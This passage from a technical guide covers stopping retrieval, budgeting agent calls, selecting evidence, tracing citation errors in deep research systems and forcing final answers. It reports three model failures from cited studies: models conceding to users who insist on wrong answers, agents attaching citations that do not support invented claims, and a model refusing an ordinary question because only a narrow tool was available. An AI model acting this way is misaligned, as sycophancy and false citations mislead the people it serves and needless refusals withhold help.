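After a result came back, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was USEFUL or USELESS. The working agent's own conversation contained neither the question nor the reply. When a source was failing, the models labelled its results USELESS 97% to 100% of the time.

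The models rarely stopped searching after judging the results useless. On 300 fresh HotpotQA questions, the three 7–8B models answered in at most 3% of cases after judging five results in a row useless, and the figure was the same on FEVER. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the software made it answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose own decisions to stop partly followed the evidence.

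Under the enforced rule, the software counts USELESS judgements and resets the count to zero after any other reply. When the count reaches five, the software withdraws the search and lookup actions and tells the model to answer.

| Task and model | Success unaided | Told its budget | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
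| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | not tested | 59.8% | not tested |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 68.6% | 75.2% | 77.7% |
| FEVER, Qwen3-8B | 68.4% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 87.7% |

The rule raised success by 2.6 to 9.7 points on HotpotQA and by 12.9 to 20.1 points on FEVER. Much of the improvement came from getting an answer at all, because agents without the rule often gave none. Their prompt left out the budget and the fact that unanswered questions counted as wrong. When the source failed throughout, Qwen3-8B without the rule answered only 8 of 300 HotpotQA questions. The gains are larger on FEVER because a random guess there is right half the time.

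That also explains why telling the agent its budget worked so well. This budget cue stated the limit, showed the remaining actions and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. But the 7–8B models tended to wait until the limit to answer. When a source was failing, they typically answered on the eighth action with a budget of eight and on the sixteenth with a budget of 16, roughly doubling their tool calls without succeeding more often. Under the enforced rule, they stopped at the same point with either budget.

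Zhang and colleagues also wrote the five-result rule into the prompt without enforcing it. The open models followed it partly or not at all, and none did as well as it had when the rule was enforced.

#### Where the enforced rule fails

The rule depends on the model recognising useless results. In one test, the source returned the right pages with the sentences containing the answer removed. These pages were still on topic, and the models judged them useless only 76% to 97% of the time. Because one USEFUL judgement resets the count, the rule can fail to stop retrieval when a source only looks promising. The enforced rule still beat the unaided agent on average, but the budget cue did better for all four open models, by 2 to 10 points.

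The rule can also stop retrieval just before a source recovers. When the source began working after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. The researchers had chosen the threshold of five using sources that recovered after at most three failures. Designers would need to base the threshold on how their own tools fail.

The model's judgements require about three to five extra model calls per question. For three of the four open models, software that searched the agent's own reasoning for phrases of judgement worked almost as well. A check that took even less computation marked a result as useless if its opening contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words. This check did about as well as the model's judgements on HotpotQA and about 3 points worse on FEVER.

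A shop should be careful about copying the last step of this experiment. After the rule fired, the model usually had to answer from memory, and correct answers earned credit on the benchmark. A model is unlikely to have learned a particular shop's return period, so when the rule fires there, the model should abstain or pass the question to a member of staff.

### Keeping part of the budget for the answer

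Any limit on the whole run must leave enough budget for the final call. Zhang and colleagues compared simple stopping policies for Qwen3-8B after the main runs. With no penalty for extra calls, the best policy was to retrieve at most seven times and use the eighth action to answer. It scored 38.8% over four conditions, compared with 31.7% for the unaided agent and 37.3% for the enforced rule. The policy was selected using the same data it was scored on, so its advantage over the enforced rule may not hold elsewhere.

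With a cap of M model calls, retrieval should therefore get at most M − 1, or M − 2 if the system also rewrites the answer. The graph agent's warning at 80% of its budget serves a similar purpose, since it comes when about six of 30 calls are left. But the agent can ignore the warning and use all the remaining calls for searching, so the software has to reserve the last one.

For time or money, the software should start another retrieval step only if

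s + r + f ≤ B

where s is the amount already spent, r is the most the next step could use, f is the most the final call could use and B is the whole budget. The value of f has to include the cost of reading the new result as well as the earlier ones.

Suppose the shop allows 20 seconds per question, a retrieval step can take up to six seconds, and the final call can take up to five. The software can start another lookup only during the first nine seconds. If the order lookup finishes ten seconds in, the software skips the policy search and makes the final call with only the delivery date. The answer should tell the customer that the agent could not check the return period.

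## Selecting the evidence that the final call reads

When retrieval ends, the software must choose what the final call will read from the tool results. It can pass on the results whole, copy the relevant passages word for word, or have another model write notes and pass on only those. Whole results take up room in the context window, excerpts leave out the surrounding text, and notes can introduce errors.

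In the returns case, the policy search might return a long help page. The final call could read all of it, or only the sentence that gives customers 30 days from delivery. If the next sentence sets a shorter period for sale items, the excerpt is accurate but misleading. Another model could instead summarize the page and the order record as "Returnable until 3 December". If that summary missed the sale rule, the error can't be detected in the final call, which receives only the summary.

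### What each form loses

A tool's full result can be long and mostly irrelevant. In an example from *UniACE* (2026), fetching a live web page returned about 13,000 characters, much of it boilerplate. Length can also reduce accuracy. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested models on results in JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. As the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, performance fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Both models are old, and current ones may perform better.

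Outdated tool results can also mislead an agent. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that filled in expense reports through on-screen forms and was misled by old snapshots of those forms. It fully itemised 71.0% of the reports when it could see every earlier tool result, 79.0% when it saw only the last five, and 91.6% when it also had a short summary of its progress. The shop would gain less from removing old results, because a delivery date does not change during the run.

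Small tool results can usually go into the final call in full. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 coding-agent runs and found that the median tool result was 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and agent software, largely because the tools were designed to return concise output. The shop could write an order lookup that returns three fields instead of forty.

A model that reads excerpts depends on software to choose the right passages. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a search agent whose software retrieved pages, ranked them and extracted passages for the model to read. The model never received 42.7% of the supporting passages that reached the extraction step. The researchers then replayed some searches and replaced a returned passage with an omitted one from the same page. When the model had otherwise received no supporting passage, success rose by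 16.7 percentage points and later searches fell by 64%, but there was no net gain when it had already received some support.

The software should therefore keep the full results after making the excerpts. Qian and colleagues built an agent that stores retrieved pages and writes short programs to filter them again or extract different passages. On BrowseComp-Plus, its success rate was 7.6 points higher than the fixed pipeline's, averaged over five models, and its last call used about a third fewer tokens. Keeping the full results helps only while the model can still act, so any second extraction has to happen before the final call.

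### Results cut short without notice

Agent software often cuts off long tool results. If nothing marks the cut, the model can assume the missing data never existed. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from records of operating-system activity. Across 720 runs, the software cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%). The cuts were unnecessary, since even the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window.

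The software kept the first part of each result, up to a fixed number of characters. Because the JSON fields always came in the same order, the cut removed whichever fields came last. When results were cut, one list still reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. If the shop's order record listed the delivery date last, the same kind of cut could remove the date from every long record.

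The agent diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early list, but 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the late list. To test whether the cut was responsible, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the software and then reintroduced the cut for a fault that the agent could detect in several ways. The agent named the right process in 14 of 15 runs without the cut and in all 15 with it, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 without the cut to 68 with it. The median rose to 76 when the researchers reversed the field order so that the most direct evidence disappeared.

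The agent had compensated for the cut by doing more work, which a strict cap on calls would prevent. Compensating also requires another way to reach the evidence. In a recording from a real deployment, the cut removed all 128 records in the list that held the evidence, and the fault was hard to detect without them. The agent failed in all five runs with the cut and succeeded in three of six without it. These runs are too few to establish how much the cut reduces accuracy.

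Two of the seven agent toolkits that Sehgal and colleagues inspected also cut results by position. LangChain's core library had a function that kept only the first 500 characters of a result, while smolagents, a toolkit from Hugging Face, removed the middle of any result over 20,000 characters. A safer method is to remove whole records, keep every field in the records that remain, and tell the model how much is missing. An example in Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* gives the model a sample of database rows with the total row count and stores the full list elsewhere.

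A truncation notice is more useful if it also suggests what to do next. In the *TurnCost* runs, models narrowed their next query 76.9% of the time when the notice explained how, compared with 44.0% (based on only 50 cases) when it only reported the truncation. A final call without tools cannot narrow a query, but it can tell the customer that the record was incomplete.

The logs should record each result's original length and whether the software cut it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that a test of a lower length limit was inconclusive because the logs kept only 2,000-character previews, which didn't show whether any result had reached the limit.

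### Saving the full result to a file

When a tool result is too long, the software can save all of it to a file and give the model a preview and the file's location. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists this as an alternative to truncation and warns that the saved file may contain unredacted secrets. A toolkit from Pydantic saves results longer than 10,000 characters by default and truncates any it cannot save.

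A model that has to open a file itself may never do so. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. The simulator wrote a report and, if the agent requested it, a second file with the same value to more decimal places. When the software supplied only the report's table of contents, three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, usually relying on the second file instead. In one case, the second file gave a pH of 2.75065. The correct option was 2.751, but GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750.

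In a test that held the simulation fixed, delivering the report this way lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 points, while GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models showed no detectable overall loss. An instruction to answer from the report helped, but one to round correctly did not. With the instruction to answer from the report, the GPT models answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value. If the final call has no tools, the software must open the file itself and include the relevant part.

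### Keeping the source with each excerpt

Each excerpt needs an identifier that leads back to its source. This could be the help page's address and revision date for the returns policy, and the order number for the delivery date. If the search finds both a 30-day and a 14-day return period, the revision dates can show which is current. Without them, the final call has no basis for choosing between the two periods.

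Identifiers also prevent the final call from counting one source several times. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) warns that several agents repeating an interpretation of one logbook entry do not corroborate it independently. Likewise, three notes that mention a 30-day period may all come from the same outdated help page.

A note may also combine facts from several sources but cite only one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a note about a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC, which the note put at about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The note cited a press release that gave the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the note did not cite.

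Readers must also be able to use the identifiers. MS-Agent, one system in the same study, sometimes cited internal note numbers that meant nothing to readers of its final reports. Software can avoid this by replacing each internal identifier with the original address before delivering the answer.

### Tracing errors through deep research systems

Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. Hirsch and colleagues studied Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark. In each, a search step reduces web pages to snippets (verbatim excerpts) or summaries, researcher agents turn these into notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent that drafts the chapters.

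The reports had poor citation recall. Their cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. To locate the errors, the researchers compared each agent's sentences with the text that agent had received, rather than with the original web pages, so an agent that repeated a mistake in that text passed the check.

#### The local test

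The test uses GPT-5 mini as a judge and examines one sentence at a time:

1. The judge copies out every input passage that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. The judge identifies which of these passages have citations and sets aside the rest. If the cited passages alone do not support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. The judge looks for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
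4. The judge keeps only the input passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise, the sentence passes.

Suppose a shop's agent writes, "You have 30 days, and return postage is free." If nothing in its input mentions free postage, that claim is a hallucination. If a note in the input promises free postage without citing a source, the agent has relied on uncited input. If the notes cite a returns page and a postage page but the answer cites neither, the answer is uncited output. If the answer cites only the returns page, its citations are insufficient.

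Snippets get a simpler test, which asks whether the full page supports the snippet. A failure means that the extraction removed necessary context.

The researchers compared the test with human judgement on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The test matched the final human label 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 for the test and 0.71 between the two human labellers. Because the test disagreed with the final label on about one sentence in four, small differences between agents mean little.

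#### Error rates at each stage

The researchers sampled up to ten sentences or snippets per agent on each of 20 questions. The table shows the share with an error.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
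| Reporter's chapter drafts | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Errors were much rarer when a step worked from one page than when it combined several. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were even more reliable than its snippets, so rewriting a page's text does not always introduce many errors.

The difference between AI-Q's snippets and notes is partly due to the tests, since notes can fail in four ways and snippets in only one. But 79% of the errors in the notes were hallucinations. Even without the citation errors, about 56% of the sampled sentences would have failed.

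The systems also used different models. AI-Q used a small model, Nemotron Nano 30B, for its researcher and GPT-5.2 for its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b throughout and hallucinated at every stage. The study did not run the same system with different models, so it cannot separate the effects of the model and the task.

One AI-Q example shows how an error can end up with convincing citations. A search summary added an unsupported claim that a US Space Force office would share tracking data through joint databases. A researcher agent repeated the claim and cited the URLs from the search. The orchestrator then put a version of the claim in the report, with links to real articles that did not support it.

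#### Why the orchestrator introduced most final errors

The researchers next worked backwards from the sentences in the final reports that failed the citation check. They tested the orchestrator first. If its handling of a sentence passed, they tested the agent that had supplied the supporting text, and continued until they found an error or reached an original page.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the traced errors and the researcher agents 14.8%, even though the orchestrator's error rate was less than half the researchers'. The orchestrator's share is larger mainly because it writes the report. Its mistakes there reach the reader, whereas a mistake in a researcher's note matters only if the orchestrator uses that part of the note.

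With citation recall of 58.7%, about 41 of every 100 sentences that need citation support lack it. An orchestrator that mishandles 31 of every 100 could account for three quarters of those failures, although this estimate is rough because the two rates come from different samples.

The tracing method also assigns more errors to the orchestrator because it stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. Eliminating the orchestrator's errors would therefore not necessarily remove 84.7% of the faulty sentences, because some would still contain an earlier mistake.

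About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the final errors and the reporter 47.4%. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator introduced all the final errors, often by attaching an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it.

#### Two fixes

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researcher notes with snippets from the pages the notes cited. The second added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

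| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction on uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a result might vary with a different sample of questions.

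Each change raised citation recall by about five points without a clear loss of quality, but the evidence is weak. If the samples were independent, the standard error of each gain would be 5.0 to 5.7 points, about as large as the gain. All three versions answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper does not report one.

Software enforces the snippet change, but the model may not follow the instruction. Uncited output still made up 13% of the final errors after the researchers added the instruction, down from 48%.

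### Separating the searcher from the writer

A system can use one agent to gather evidence and another to write the final answer, or use one agent for both. A separate writing agent can start with only the selected evidence and no search tools, but it may lack details that the search agent retrieved and left out.

*FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides research and writing between two agents. The first browses the web, saves the original pages and writes notes that cite them. The second has no web tools and writes the report from the saved files, one section at a time. It can open the original pages as well as the notes, so it does not depend entirely on the first agent's summaries.

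Merging the two agents lowered the system's score from 52.76 to 42.41 on RACE, the report-quality measure also used in the AI-Q experiment. RACE uses a language model to compare each report with a reference report, and a score of 50 means the two are equal in quality. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the merged agent began writing too early and had too little room for both jobs.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of separation. The merged agent had three rounds for everything, while the original system had three rounds for research and unlimited rounds for writing. Writing section by section also helped on its own, since a separate writer that produced the whole report at once scored only 47.63. The baseline of 52.76 may also be too high, because it is the score on the full benchmark, while Zhu and colleagues say they ran these tests on ten questions. On those ten, the complete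 system scored 51.18 with the same research budget.

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan in which planning agents divide a report into sections and each researcher agent investigates and writes one section. This avoids compressing the evidence into a summary for a separate writer. Editor agents then revise the assembled draft.

Replacing the section researchers with one researcher for the whole report lowered the average score on two benchmarks from 63.91 to 62.07. This is evidence for dividing the work by section, although the two versions also used different amounts of computation. It is not evidence for or against a separate writer, because whoever did the research also wrote the text in both versions. Removing the editors lowered the average only to 63.30.

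Neither comparison measured whether the evidence supported the reports' claims. In another test, Zhu and colleagues replaced full web pages with summaries from a smaller model. The cost of research fell from $3.77 to $2.00 per question, while the RACE score barely changed, from 51.18 to 51.14. But notes and summaries can introduce errors that mislead the reader without changing a quality score such as RACE.

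The AI-Q results suggest a compromise in which a separate writer reads original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. The returns question is too small to need a separate writer. A separate writer is more useful when the evidence is too long for one model to handle, or when the designer wants the writer to have no access to the search tools.

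## Withdrawing the tools and obtaining an answer

Suppose the shop's agent has looked up the order, run one policy search that found nothing, and requested a second search just as it reaches its cap. The run contains a delivery date, an unfinished tool call and no text for the customer. The software can still try to force a final answer by withdrawing the tools and calling the model once more. This can guarantee that no further tool runs, but the model may still write something useless or nothing.

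### The procedure

The software first deals with any tool calls that the model has requested but that have not yet run. Each call in the conversation needs a matching result, so the software can either run the call or put a short message in place of the result, such as "Not run: retrieval has ended." Running the call makes sense for a quick lookup that may supply the missing policy. A call that would issue a refund should get the message instead.

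The software then withdraws the tools. It can leave their descriptions out of the request, or keep them and set the tool choice to "none", which forbids calls.

The next step is to tell the model to answer now, using only the results already retrieved, and to state what is missing if they don't settle the question. This instruction may have to override an earlier one. In *LongSearchEval*, a test of 16 models on long web searches, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) told their agents to keep using the tools when evidence was insufficient, instead of ending with a refusal. A model without tools can't follow that rule, so the final instruction has to permit abstention explicitly.

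The final call also needs enough output tokens, because a model that reasons before it answers can reach its limit while still reasoning. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) allowed 16,384 tokens per reply. When Qwen3.5 had no evidence, 11% of its replies still failed, mostly because they reached that limit without an answer line.

Finally, the software validates the text and retries a fixed number of times if it fails. In outline:

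```
for call in pending_calls:
    if call is a safe lookup and the budget allows it:
        add the result of running call to messages
    else:
        add "Not run: retrieval has ended" as its result

add final_instruction to messages

for attempt in 1 to 2:
    reply = call_model(messages, tool_choice = "none",
                       max_output_tokens = reserved_tokens)
    if valid(reply):
        return reply, log(forced = true, origin = "model", attempt)
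    add a correction that fits the fault to messages

return fixed_message, log(forced = true, origin = "fallback")
```

The validity check should reject empty text, text cut off at the token limit, and raw tool-call syntax. The correction depends on the fault. If a reply is cut off, for example, the software can ask for a shorter one. The fixed message can give the delivery date and link to the policy, as it can after a failed rewrite.

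The log should also record which limit ended the run. Otherwise, the shop can't tell whether a poor answer came from a normal run or from one the software cut short.

The time budget also has to cover retries. In the earlier example with 20 seconds per question, reserving time for a second five-second attempt at the final call means the last lookup has to start within the first four seconds instead of the first nine.

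### What the toolkits do at a limit

When an agent reaches its limit, some toolkits return a fixed message, some return whatever the run contains, and some call the model one last time. LangChain's older agents offer the first and third options through the *early_stopping_method* setting. The default, "force", returns a sentence saying that the agent reached a time or iteration limit, while "generate" calls the model once more to answer from the previous steps. Support for "generate" varies, and in LangChain 0.3 the basic agent class raises an error for any setting other than "force".

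A generated answer isn't always better than a fixed message. An old example in LangChain's *Max Iterations* uses a deliberately awkward prompt that makes an agent call a failing tool repeatedly. After two iterations, the "force" stopping method returns "Agent stopped due to max iterations.", which makes the failure obvious. With the "generate" method, the model writes "Jester is the tool to use for this question", which looks like an answer but is useless to the user.

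LangChain now keeps those settings in a package for older code, and its current agents have separate limits for model calls and tool calls. At the model-call limit, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* ends the run by default, or raises an error if the developer prefers. When the model exceeds the tool-call limit, LangChain by default blocks the extra calls and lets the model continue, so it can still write an answer. But the model can also keep requesting blocked calls, so developers who use this setting also need a limit on model calls that leaves room for the answer.

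The AI SDK, a toolkit from Vercel, stops its standard agent after 20 steps by default. According to the AI SDK's *Loop Control*, a stop condition takes effect when the last step produced tool results, so a run can end with new evidence but no answer. Developers can prevent this with prepareStep, a function that runs before each step and can change that step's tools, tool choice, output limit and reasoning setting. Step numbers start at zero, so with the default limit the function would withdraw the tools at step 19, the last one.

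The AI SDK documentation also describes a "done" tool, which takes the final answer as its argument and ends the loop. The developer can require a tool call at every step, so the model can finish only by calling "done". prepareStep, which can force a particular tool, could force "done" at the last step. The software could then read the answer from the tool's argument, although the model could still put an unsupported claim there.

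An agent built with Haystack, deepset's open-source toolkit, stops after 100 steps by default. Each step consists of a model call and any tools it requests, so if the model requests a tool in the last step, the run ends on a tool result. According to deepset's *Agent* documentation, the software then reports "max_agent_steps" as the reason for stopping. Sample code in the documentation checks for this value and adds a fixed apology for running out of steps. A developer who wants a written answer could instead send the conversation to a separate model call without tools.

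Haystack reports a different reason, "length", when a reply reaches the output limit. By default it stops there to avoid repeatedly resending the same request. Another sample from deepset asks once for a shorter continuation, which still counts towards the step limit.

The agent toolkit from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, carries out most of the procedure by default. According to OpenRouter's *Basic Usage*, if a stop condition takes effect while the model is still requesting tools, the toolkit runs the pending calls, adds a user message instructing the model to give a final answer, and calls the model again with tool choice set to "none". Developers can change the instruction, omit it or turn off the final call. Without the instruction, some models write a tool call as ordinary text, and the user sees the raw syntax.

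This default is risky for agents that can take actions. If the shop's agent requests a refund just as it reaches its limit, the toolkit issues the refund and then prompts the model for its answer. A stop condition therefore can't replace a check on the refund tool.

OpenRouter also warns that some smaller models occasionally treat a successful tool call as the end of the task and return nothing. Its toolkit retries once. If the second reply is also empty, the run ends normally with empty text, unless the developer has turned on a strict setting that raises an error. A shop that keeps the default has to check for empty text itself, or the customer may receive a blank reply.

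### Models that have the evidence and do not answer

A forced final answer can fail even when the model has everything it needs. Pagadala and colleagues studied this while testing whether models could correct their own mistakes. They asked each model BrowseComp-Plus questions without evidence and kept the wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer back into a conversation with the same model and varied the evidence it received. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that has already told the customer "14 days" and then finds the 30-day policy.

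#### With passages supplied and no search

The first experiment used four open models and 709 questions. The models had no search tools and received either no evidence, passages on the topic without the answer, partial evidence, or passages that included the answer. The conversation contained either no earlier answer, a hesitant or confident wrong answer from the assistant, or a message from a user who was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The researchers tested 26,665 combinations of model, question, evidence and wording. If a reply reached the token limit or lacked a readable answer line, they asked once more for a final answer and allowed up to 512 tokens for it.

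The table shows how often each model was right when the passages included the answer.

| Model | No earlier answer | Confident wrong answer from the assistant | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models mostly followed the evidence rather than their own earlier answers. Nemotron repeated its confident wrong answer in 27.5% of replies and agreed with the insistent user in 49.1%.

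The gpt-oss model failed in a different way. When the user insisted, it failed to give 67 correct answers that it had given without the pressure. It abstained in 34 of these cases and adopted the user's answer in only 19. Some of the abstentions may be refusals to confirm a false claim, since the insistent user had asked for confirmation. The request and the pressure always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

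For a model like Nemotron, the software could leave the agent's earlier guesses out of the final call, but it can't leave out a customer's mistaken belief, because that is often part of the question.

#### With search tools

In the second experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron worked as search agents. Each search returned five results with short previews, and the agent could open any page it found. After 20 rounds, the software withdrew the tools and prompted the agent to answer.

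On 100 questions, having the wrong answer in the conversation raised the share of final answers that gave it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Better retrieval did not clearly improve accuracy. When the researchers returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of answer-containing pages that the agents' searches found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6.

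The researchers then controlled what the agents found, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. They ran each one with and without the wrong answer in the conversation. In one version, they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of these runs.

In another version, the researchers gave the agent the decisive passage at the start and still let it search. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 but only 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with giving the agent an on-topic passage that lacked the answer. Both models had answered 89% of the same questions correctly with the same passages and no search tools.

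Nemotron did worse with search tools largely because it often kept searching and then failed to answer. Its 51 completed runs with the decisive passage ended as follows.

| Ending | Runs |
|---|---|
| Readable and correct | 21 |
| Readable but not correct | 5 |
| No text after 20 rounds of searching | 19 |
| Text without a readable answer line | 6 |

When Nemotron gave a readable answer, it was right 81% of the time, close to its accuracy without search. In the 19 runs where the model returned nothing, the software had enforced the limit and withdrawn the tools as intended. Better retrieval couldn't have fixed these runs, because the evidence was present from the first round.

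The experiment doesn't show why the replies were empty. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode and limited replies before the final request to 4,096 tokens, but they did not vary either setting. Nemotron 3 Nano is a small model, so the rate of 19 in 51 may not apply to stronger models. Qwen3.5 failed this way only once when it reached the round limit with the decisive passage.

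#### Failures of the parser

Six runs had unreadable text partly because the scoring program, or parser, accepted an answer only on a line beginning "Exact answer:", and Nemotron sometimes put that label in bold. When Pagadala and colleagues removed the bold markers and rescored the runs, four more answers counted as correct. That brings the total to 25 of 51, still far below 89%, so the empty replies account for most of the shortfall.

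The proportions were similar across all versions of the search experiment. Nemotron gave no readable answer in 118 of 203 completed runs. Of those 118 replies, 92 were empty and 23 had the bold label. Qwen3.5 gave no readable answer in 50 of 199 runs. None of those replies was empty, but 31 ended in repetition and four had the bold label. A better parser can handle the bold label, but an empty or repetitive reply needs a retry or a different model.

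Parser errors can create a false experimental result. In a side test with a small model, all 800 replies were correct, but the parser accepted only 154 of the 400 from conversations without a wrong answer and none of the 400 from conversations with one. The wrong answer therefore appeared to have a strong effect. Many replies ended with a source marker, which the prompt had requested but the parser treated as part of the answer. In another test, the parser rejected "115 students" because its list of accepted answers contained only "115".

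The shop's validator should therefore ignore harmless formatting, and the log should keep the original text. If the validator rejects a correct answer because of bold type, the retry wastes a model call and may produce a worse answer.

### Recovering from an invalid ending

Liu and colleagues built a retry into their agent software and recorded how often the retry produced the final answer. They ran 16 models once on each of 100 web-research tasks, with up to 120 iterations per run. At the end of each run, the software rejected an answer if it was empty, endlessly repetitive or malformed, or if it consisted of tool-call syntax or page metadata. It also rejected any answer the model gave before reading text from at least one page.

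If an ending failed these checks but the run contained usable evidence, the software could ask the model for a new answer, up to two times. The model received everything it had already collected but could no longer use tools. If there was no usable evidence, the software kept the invalid ending as a fallback, because asking again would have encouraged the model to invent an answer. Similarly, if neither lookup returned anything, a shop could skip the forced answer and send its fixed message.

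Each answer had a label showing where it came from. Of the 1,600 final responses, 1,567 came from the agent in the normal way, 20 from the recovery step and 13 from the fallback. The software marked 17 of the 20 recovered answers as valid.

This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about agents that run out of calls. None of the 1,600 runs reached the iteration limit, so the recovery step repaired runs that ended badly rather than searches that were cut off. The group also included many models stronger than Nemotron 3 Nano.

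With the labels, a designer can score recovered answers separately. Here they were barely 1% of all answers, too few to affect the averages much. In a system where a third of runs need recovery, an average over all answers could hide how often the agent fails to finish by itself.

A final response can pass the validity check and still contain incorrect answers. The software marked 98.3% of final responses as valid, but when a separate model checked the individual answers in them against their cited pages, it found 3,863 of 7,685 (50%) correct.

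### Removing the tools or only forbidding calls

Leaving tool descriptions out of the final request and setting tool choice to "none" both prevent further tool calls, but leaving the descriptions out interferes with prompt caching. With prompt caching, providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it in the next request. Tool descriptions are part of that beginning, so removing them forces the provider to process the conversation again. OpenRouter keeps the descriptions for this reason.

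However, a tool's description can affect the answer even if the model never calls the tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 simple questions, first without tools and then with a tool that was related to the topic but useless for the question. For example, a model asked which instrument measures wind speed might have a weather lookup. The models could call the tool or ignore it. Overall, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

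| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
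| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Unnecessary calls can't explain the whole drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials but lost 76 points. It correctly named the anemometer without the tool, but when the tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model apparently treated the tool's narrow purpose as a limit on what it could discuss.

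The added instruction told the model that tools were optional and did not restrict its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly when the tool didn't fit. With this instruction, the overall share of correct answers rose to 88.0%. But on separate questions that did need the tool, GPT-OSS 20B's use of it fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. This drop wouldn't matter in a final call, where the model can't use tools anyway.

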